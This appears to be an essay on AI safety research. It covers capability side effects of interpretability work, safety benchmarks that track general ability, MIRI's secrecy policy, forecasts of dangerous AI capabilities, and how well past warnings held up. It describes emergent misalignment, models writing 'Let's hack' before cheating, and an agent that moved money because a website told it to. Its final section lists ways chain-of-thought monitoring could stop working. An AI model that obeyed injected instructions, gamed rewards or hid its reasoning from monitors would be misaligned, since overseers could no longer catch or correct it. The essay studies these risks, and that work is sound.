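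*Interpretability externalities case study* points out that the developers of H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a model architecture announced in December 2022, said this work had inspired them, even though it doesn't sound like a way to make models faster. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with the others, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. H3 mainly uses a state space model instead, which carries a running summary forward and needs computation that grows roughly as n log n for a text of n words. Going from 2,000 words to 32,000 multiplies the computation for attention by 256 but for a state space model by only about 22.

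Earlier state space models had been poor at language, and the H3 team used small tasks, one of them modelled on induction heads, to find out what was missing. Another architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same Anthropic work. Hobbhahn and Chan say that the researchers behind two capability papers, apparently those on H3 and Hyena, confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation.

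The influence was real, but it may not have mattered much. Chan wrote in the comments on the case study that other groups had credited interpretability before, and that he knew of no resulting gain that had lasted as models grew. Researchers who build extra structure into neural networks usually find that scaling up works better, though attention is an exception. Chan also cautioned that if lasting gains are so rare, past cases provide little information about the risk, and a single lasting gain could have a very large effect.

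Chan's claim looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Mamba, a later architecture co-designed by one of H3's developers, reuses part of H3. Companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have released language models that combine Mamba with attention. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also credits close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements", although it counts engineers' informal analysis as interpretability. Still, researchers were developing state space models well before Anthropic published its work on induction heads. They might have found the same weakness some other way, so the work may have made little difference.

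In early 2022, anyone could have guessed that understanding models better might help people improve them, but it would have been much harder to guess that this particular finding would help the developers of a rival to attention. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety more than capabilities, and thought it might take years after publication to find out. Another replied that people who aren't trying to improve performance are unlikely to do so by accident, since many people try on purpose and find it hard. That is a good reason to expect few interpretability papers to be dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone predict which ones will be.

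### Tests that developers can train for

Safety researchers also write tests, partly to help developers notice dangerous abilities or bad behavior before releasing a model. But once a test is public, developers can compete for the highest score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) as an implicit competition among developers.

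GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with Google. It was written for research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors don't fully understand. That research needed questions whose answers non-experts couldn't easily check. But AI companies also need hard questions with known answers to measure progress in reasoning, and they soon started quoting GPQA scores when they launched models.

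This use was easy to foresee too. It is less clear that the use sped anything up, because companies had plenty of other exams and could have written their own. A benchmark probably matters most when it measures something that developers want but have no other way to measure.

Publishing a test can also do harm without making any model more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan worry about "leaking the alignment test set". If researchers publish their best tests for deception, companies might train models until they pass, and the models might still deceive people in ways nobody thought to test. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want researchers to keep some tests in reserve.

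### Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed choosing research that improves safety relative to general capabilities, preferably without increasing them. A more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Two methods might improve a safety score equally, one by making the whole model smarter and the other without making it more capable, but only the second would clearly reduce the risk.

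The rule requires researchers to measure how much their method advances the safety goal and how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. The paper's example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection while barely changing accuracy.

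Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a risk sheet for researchers to fill in about their own papers. In it, they explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and describe a way it might speed up general capabilities or bring dangers forward. They also say whether it makes progress on tasks that ordinary capabilities research already covers, and whether the safety gain depends on making the model more capable.

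Authors answering these questions would quickly have flagged scaling laws. They probably would not have foreseen that work on induction heads would lead to H3, since they can only write down the uses they think of. They also have an interest in judging their own work favorably.

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training models on users' preferences, as RLHF does, had "predictable capabilities externalities" (their term for capability side effects), because users prefer smarter models. They were right to expect a side effect, but the measurements they recommended might not have detected it, since tests of general ability, such as the exams OpenAI gave GPT-4, don't measure how easy a model is to use or sell.

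Some safety researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require more capable models, and that safety researchers can leave capability advances to the many others already working on them and then use the results.

### How much do safety tests measure capability?

Two years later Ren and colleagues, with Hendrycks among them, checked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. Their method had three steps:

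1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was zero and all 12 had the same spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum was each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
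3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. This is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed, and around zero if the rankings are unrelated.

They flipped some scores so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything under 40% low. Some of their results were:

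| Safety benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
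| Human-written jailbreaks | still refuses harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly tracked general ability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. Small changes in what a benchmark measures can greatly affect how closely it tracks general ability. The Brier score, which they used to compare how well models judged their own uncertainty, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

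These figures can't show whether a safety project will have a capability side effect. More capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but work on TruthfulQA doesn't necessarily make models more capable. Someone could train a model on a long list of popular myths and raise its score without making it any better at maths. A low correlation doesn't rule out a side effect either. Resistance to jailbreaks is not a sign of general ability, but it makes a chatbot easier to sell. The study also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, and no calculation of this kind would have revealed the link between induction heads and H3.

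The correlations may not last, because models change. ANLI, a test of reasoning about sentences built to fool the models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from ability, but by 2024 its correlation with ability was 81.5%. The sample was also only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the models were closely related. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole analysis on the much more capable models released since.

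Ren and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which safety benchmarks will track capability. They support this by listing plausible arguments for and against working on each subject and showing that the arguments don't settle the matter. But they didn't ask anyone to make predictions and then score them. They skipped the arguments about weapons knowledge because they thought the correlation was obviously negative, and they were right. It would be easy to test their conclusion properly by asking researchers to predict the correlations for new benchmarks before anyone calculates them.

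Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which starts from abstract arguments about risk and works towards experiments, is a counterproductive guide to research. Their data don't support such a broad claim. An alignment theorist could reply that MT-Bench doesn't measure what theorists worry about, and Ren and colleagues themselves say that current benchmarks may miss the most serious problems.

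### MIRI's non-disclosure policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, decided in 2018 that it couldn't predict these effects well enough to publish freely. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness.

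MIRI was trying to make vague ideas about goals and intelligence precise enough to reason about. It thought its insights might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result. This helps people avoid errors but doesn't make computers faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. But the work might be dangerous if the insights were more like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI could not tell which its insights would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

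The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Some of them had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't worked out whether the ideas would advance capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI expected the policy to reduce outside feedback and make it harder to hire and raise money.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the undisclosed project its director, Nate Soares, was most excited about had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the project. He didn't mention secrecy, but outside critics might have helped MIRI find its mistakes sooner.

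A small team that Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023 provides more direct evidence about secrecy. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes what it was like for Kwa, a member of the team. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because those ideas were close to capability insights. Before sharing anything outside, members had to work out which of their thoughts had come from his, so they tended to share nothing. Kwa thinks they were "overly cautious". When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. But Jeremy Gillen, another member, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life.

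Kwa suggests that researchers could work in public until they start getting impressive results, then go private. This seems sensible for work like MIRI's, where a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once. It would be less useful for work like the induction heads paper, where a single finding was enough to inspire another team.

MIRI's warning hasn't been tested, because it was about what would happen if the research succeeded. Still, the policy probably didn't keep much from AI companies. MIRI wrote in 2018 that the danger would be smaller if existing deep learning methods were already close to producing very powerful AI, and companies have since made most of their progress by extending those methods. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus.

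### Publish or keep quiet?

In 2023, interpretability researchers debated whether they too should be more secretive. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher they consulted, agreed that people should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities. But he thought that worrying about indirect effects was "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile", and that newcomers in particular worried far too much.

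A contributor named Lucius was more worried. He thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still very bad. In his view, safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and anyone who understood that much could probably build far better models. If he is right, the field's fairly harmless record is weak evidence about what will happen if it succeeds. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly warn that publishing five minor results without harm doesn't show that a major one will be safe.

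Secrecy would also slow safety work. One participant in the comments quoted an argument that interpretability will improve mainly through use, as software libraries do when thousands of people make small corrections. The person who made the argument would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if, five years on, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. The numbers are only illustrative. A University of Melbourne academic added that colleagues in his department already publish many machine learning papers. If open publication attracts some of them to interpretability, they will have less time for pure capabilities work.

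*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a post from October 2023, complained that the safety community was becoming paralysed because people could describe almost anything as speeding up AI. Some safety research does depend on more capable AI. Before GPT-3, safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory and toy problems. Christiano found that debate and similar methods needed much larger models than he had expected.

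Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let other people improve capabilities works well for this problem, because companies were going to build larger models anyway. It helps less with interpretability. If Lucius is right, safety researchers can't leave the dangerous part to someone else, because that part is the understanding they need to make models safe.

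## How well do experts forecast dangerous AI capabilities?

Most people who argued about the side effects of safety research never wrote down a prediction that anyone could score. But other researchers have asked experts for probabilities and dates, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to show how good they were.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these subjects. Others were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting things like elections and wars but usually no specialist knowledge. The organisers later checked the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports, both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went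 on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

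The superforecasters' 2.3% would earn a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to misjudge all four.

Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were more accurate on AI, but not on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and again the experts were further off. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This made their AI forecasts more accurate, but it may reflect optimism about their own subjects more than special insight.

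Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting "no" does well on such questions, as it would have done for Finley's tornadoes. Taking the median of the forecasts helped a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

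### When would AI match expert virologists?

For its next study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed experiments. Most of them thought this would happen after 2030. The institute ran the comparison together with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

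The study also asked experts how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose fivefold to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the difference would amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year. The experts thought AI was at least five years from matching the virologists, but it had practically done so already.

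The test covers knowledge, though, and making a virus also takes practical skill. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. The three main ones were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that scientists often use in gene therapy. Half the novices had only the internet and the others also had language models from mid-2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were in, 77 forecasters predicted how many people would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median forecasts with the outcome:

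| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time nearly everyone overestimated AI, and the virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it was to learn. Only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But even allowing for chance, the true success rate with language models was probably no higher than about 13%, so the forecast of 27% was still much too high.

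The trial provides little evidence about the better models that came later. The forecasters expected success rates of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030 if the trial were repeated with new models. Those numbers could be far too low, given how the earlier group's forecasts for the virology test turned out.

One result of this second survey casts some doubt on the first. The survey took place after o3 had matched the virologists, so if respondents accepted the earlier experts' reasoning, their estimate of the risk in 2028 should have been nearer 1.5%. The median was 0.3% again. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were different people, the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Still, it looks as though a model can pass the test that one group of experts named as a warning sign without making the next group much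 more worried.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The median forecasts turned out like this:

| | Latest figure when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
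|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
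| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts for such a fast-moving field, and the two on research tasks and hard maths were almost exactly right. The worst benchmark forecast was for hacking, which is also the most dangerous ability on the list. Some respondents said they expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny, so their mistake was at least partly about how companies behave.

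Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time, although three questions are too few to prove much.

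OpenAI's new rating for weapons meant, roughly, that a model could give meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant subject. The rating could be accurate even though language models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory trial. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Epoch thinks GPT-5.2, which came later, met OpenAI's standard. A company's rating of its own model is also a different kind of evidence from a trial that observes people trying to grow cells.

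Forecasts made in 2026 have fallen behind faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, as AISI does for hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

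*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons at 50% success were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has kept the same pace since May, it will be roughly 14 hours by the end of December, four times what both experts and superforecasters predicted. It would also have passed eight hours in October, which the median expert expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

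Working closely with the measurements doesn't seem to prevent such errors. The forecaster behind the blog Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too optimistic about the 2025 benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. On 14 January 2026 the same forecaster, who has since joined METR, registered new predictions. A month later, the forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the ones about software "already feel much too conservative".

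### The surprise of emergent misalignment

All of these forecasters were answering questions somebody else had thought of, but some dangers come from behaviour nobody has thought to ask about.

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had given OpenAI's GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on examples of code with security flaws that the user wasn't told about. The model then started giving malicious advice and praising Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. Evans explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that this did not happen when they trained it on similar code without the flaws. It also mostly didn't happen when users in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance for a computer security class.

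Before publishing, the team asked people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising. The respondents did not expect it. Evans calls this "a little survey" and gives no figures, so we can't tell how wrong or how confident they were. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper, describes the effect as "highly unexpected", but bases this on the same survey. Evans also knows of no theory that had predicted the result, which is perhaps better evidence that it was unexpected.

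The result now has a plausible explanation. A chatbot has learned to play a helpful character, and the new examples show that character quietly sabotaging people's code. A character who is bad in general fits those examples more naturally than one who is kind and honest except when writing Python. As with the killer mousepox virus, the result is much easier to predict in hindsight.

Knowing about it helped the researchers guess what else might happen. They trained a model on 90 harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and it took on Hitler's politics, much as they had suspected it might. But they were surprised again when a model trained on nineteenth-century bird names began to behave as if it were the nineteenth century. Evans also says that Anthropic had been using models without the usual restrictions for internal tests and didn't realise that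 the training had given them some malicious tendencies.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested more systematically whether anyone can foresee such effects. They trained three language models towards one trait at a time, such as cooperation or claiming to be sentient, using 50 examples each time, and measured what happened to 23 other traits. They then compared several ways of predicting the changes. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the changes in the right order, and 0 that it was useless:

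| Way of predicting the side effects | Correlation with what happened |
|---|---|
| Run the same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Tell the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Ask Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Assume that traits go together as they do in people | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models available, predicted the side effects of training better than chance, but a cheap experiment did much better. Some of the side effects would worry a developer who assumed that good traits go together. For example, training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to carry out harmful requests. The study didn't include human forecasters, and it would be useful to know whether alignment researchers can beat 0.35.

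### Which research ideas will work?

A reviewer who calls a project dangerous is also predicting that it will work, and researchers are often bad at predicting this. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed specialists in language processing 45 pairs of competing ideas from recent papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Accuracy rose only to 60% when the researchers counted just the specialist who had turned out to be most accurate on each topic.

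The test was in one way harder than most real decisions, because both ideas in each pair came from the same published paper, so someone had already weeded out the hopeless ones. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. But reviewers of dangerous research face the same problem when there are several promising methods and only one would be a serious hazard.

Ordinary language models did no better than guessing. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 older comparisons and let it use summaries of related papers, it got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right. That is 29 pairs, against 22 for the specialists. The difference isn't big, but the trained model also got 77% right on a much larger set of 1,585 pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with this kind of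 training match or beat the leading general-purpose ones.

A model can learn to predict which research ideas will work by training on the results of thousands of past experiments. Nobody could train a model to recognise dangerous research this way, because there aren't thousands of known outcomes to learn from.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. Forecasters have also tended to revise their predictions toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters moved the median date for AI that can replace a company's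 software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that another's forecast moved by a similar amount.

Todd is broadly right about test scores. People underestimated AI on the Olympiad, the virology test, the hacking competitions and METR's tasks, and SWE-Bench is the main exception. Outside tests, people overestimated AI in the laboratory trial, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. Naam estimates that they are 33 times too high for work inside OpenAI. But AI revenue was nearly twice what forecasters had expected.

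Routinely adjusting forecasts toward faster progress would be risky. Most of these forecasts cover the same few years, when AI improved unusually quickly, so they are not independent evidence of a permanent bias. The climate questions from 2022 show that forecasters can be just as wrong about a technology that falls short of expectations.

It is also unclear whether to ask experts or superforecasters. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI in 2022, but superforecasters were more accurate than virologists on the laboratory trial. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to be able to complete long tasks sooner than experts did.

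Most of the errors in these surveys were about timing. The biologists in the 2025 study knew which ability to worry about but got the date wrong by at least five years. That is a serious mistake for anyone planning to have defences ready by 2030, but they would still know what to defend against. Failing to foresee emergent misalignment was a different kind of error, about what could happen at all. Tournaments can't measure such errors because the organisers have to think of a danger before they can ask about it, so a good score shows only that someone can judge dangers the organisers have already identified.

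### From capability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would provide only a small part of what is needed to judge how dangerous it is. For example, whether someone uses AI to cause an epidemic depends only partly on the model. That person has to want an epidemic, get useful help from the model despite its safeguards, obtain the DNA, do the laboratory work and release a pathogen that spreads faster than health services can contain it.

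The biologists thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the annual risk of a major epidemic would rise to 1.25%. If companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, they thought the risk would fall to 0.4%, close to its original level. Forecasting the harm therefore requires predicting what companies and legislators will do, and the hacking forecasts for 2025 suggest that AI forecasters are not especially good at that.

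Forecasters who predict capabilities accurately don't seem to agree more about harm. Parry and colleagues looked at the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, close to everyone else's, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference. In the 2022 tournament, researchers found no link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the long-term risks to humanity.

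Such disagreements will take a long time to settle. An annual risk of 0.3% means a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind, and an annual risk of 1.5% still means an 86% chance. Ten years without one would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure, whereas forecasts of AI benchmark results can be checked within a year.

Something similar happens with consequences unrelated to weapons. The people who forecast 2025 FrontierMath results almost perfectly also predicted half the revenue that AI companies actually earned and three times the actual level of public concern. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave only a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster 18%, that AI progress would become three times as fast if AI did better than human researchers at month-long projects. Someone who disagreed with them about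 this speedup could share all their forecasts of AI capabilities and still reach a very different view of the danger.

AI may soon do much of this forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters on that test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting bots, but by a margin too small to be meaningful. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that it is still unclear whether AI can do as well on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. Researchers face such a question when they judge a hazard, because they must estimate how much more likely the harm becomes if the research goes ahead.

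## Which warnings about AI research directions can now be checked?

Unlike forecasters in a tournament, most people who warn about AI give no probability or date. But their warnings can still describe a harm and its cause, and people can check both after a few years. Since 2018, researchers have published prominent warnings about AI misuse, about losing the ability to follow models' reasoning, and about agents that act without human control. They were right about much of what would go wrong, but less accurate about which research would cause it.

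### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described 19 ways people might use AI to attack others. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were both then at OpenAI. The paper covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. That period ended in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

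Six of their warnings, from all three areas they covered (digital, physical and political security), have turned out like this:

| Warning | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals will imitate people's voices and faces | Large frauds, and fake calls from officials | Hit |
| AI will find and exploit software flaws | A spying campaign run almost entirely by AI | Hit |
| Attackers will exploit weaknesses in AI systems | Such attacks occur, but the total harm is unknown | Unresolved |
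| Terrorists will attack with autonomous drones | No such attack seems to have become public | False alarm so far |
| Fake recordings of politicians will mislead the public | Many fakes, with no proven effect on a national election | Unresolved |
| Governments will automate surveillance | They did, and some had already begun | Hit, but an easy one |

The warning about imitation was the most impressive. In 2018 few people could fake a voice convincingly, but Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why computers could not learn to do it perfectly. They also suggested that a chatbot might eventually pass for someone else in a video chat. In early 2024, about a year after the paper's five-year period ended, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. In 2025 an impostor using an AI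 imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted three foreign ministers.

AI hacking took longer to appear. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected one within 12 months. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported came in 2025. Their report also describes a scenario in which criminals use AI to build ransomware, which locks people out of their devices until they pay. Tens of millions of people each pay €300, or billions of euros in total. No known AI-built ransomware has done anything on that scale.

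The report was a poor guide to which research would produce AI hackers. It predicted that attackers would use reinforcement learning, and described software that would search for flaws much as DeepMind's AlphaGo searched for moves in the board game Go. It did discuss programs that write text, but as tools for phishing and propaganda. AI's hacking ability, including that of Mythos Preview, came mainly from general progress in language models. Reinforcement learning did contribute, but as a later stage in training those models. A funder who had used the report in 2018 to decide which research to watch would probably have given too little attention to language models.

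Something similar happened with weaknesses in AI systems. The standard example in 2018 was a stop sign with a few pixels changed so that a self-driving car would misread it. Attackers now more often hide instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read and obey. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) mentions an agent that explained it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to". This weakness hardly existed in 2018, because language models could not yet follow instructions written in ordinary language. Gaining that ability made them both useful and vulnerable to this kind of attack.

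The report was weakest on physical attacks. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let one person launch an attack with many drones, and in one of their scenarios a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb recognises a German finance minister and kills her. Cheap drones have since killed many people, above all in Ukraine, but armies use far more of them than terrorists do, and people still steer most of them. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 smuggled drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot.

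The warning about fake recordings is harder to score. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won. Brundage and colleagues also expected that good fakes would make it easier for people to deny real evidence. In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his own staff had apparently confirmed that it was real. Nobody knows how to measure the total damage from such episodes, since each may do little harm but together they may make people trust recordings less.

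Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and they expected attacks to grow only if nobody developed adequate defences. Both qualifications are reasonable, but they make the report hard to prove wrong. For example, good police work could explain why its warning about drones did not come true, though there is little evidence for this.

### Losing sight of what models are thinking

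Korbak and colleagues published a much narrower warning in July 2025. Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer, usually another AI model, can check it for signs of trouble. This works surprisingly often, because models about to cheat sometimes write things like "Let's hack". Monitorability is how far the written reasoning lets an overseer see what a model is doing and why.

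The way leading AI models are built gives reason to expect them to write down some of their work on hard problems. Nearly all are transformers, which produce text one word (or part of a word) at a time. For each word, information passes through a fixed series of layers, from first to last. It can't go back from a late layer to an early one unless the model writes something down and then reads it. A model that needs more steps than it has layers must therefore put some of its work into the text. It normally writes in a language people understand, because it learned from human writing.

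Korbak and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, thought developers could destroy this advantage in four ways:

- by greatly scaling up reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, so that the reasoning drifts away from readable English;
- by training the reasoning itself, for example to be shorter or less offensive, so that it no longer shows how the model reached its answer;
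- by training the final answers to look good, which can also change the reasoning because the same parameters produce both;
- by adopting new architectures (basic designs) that let a model reason at length without writing.

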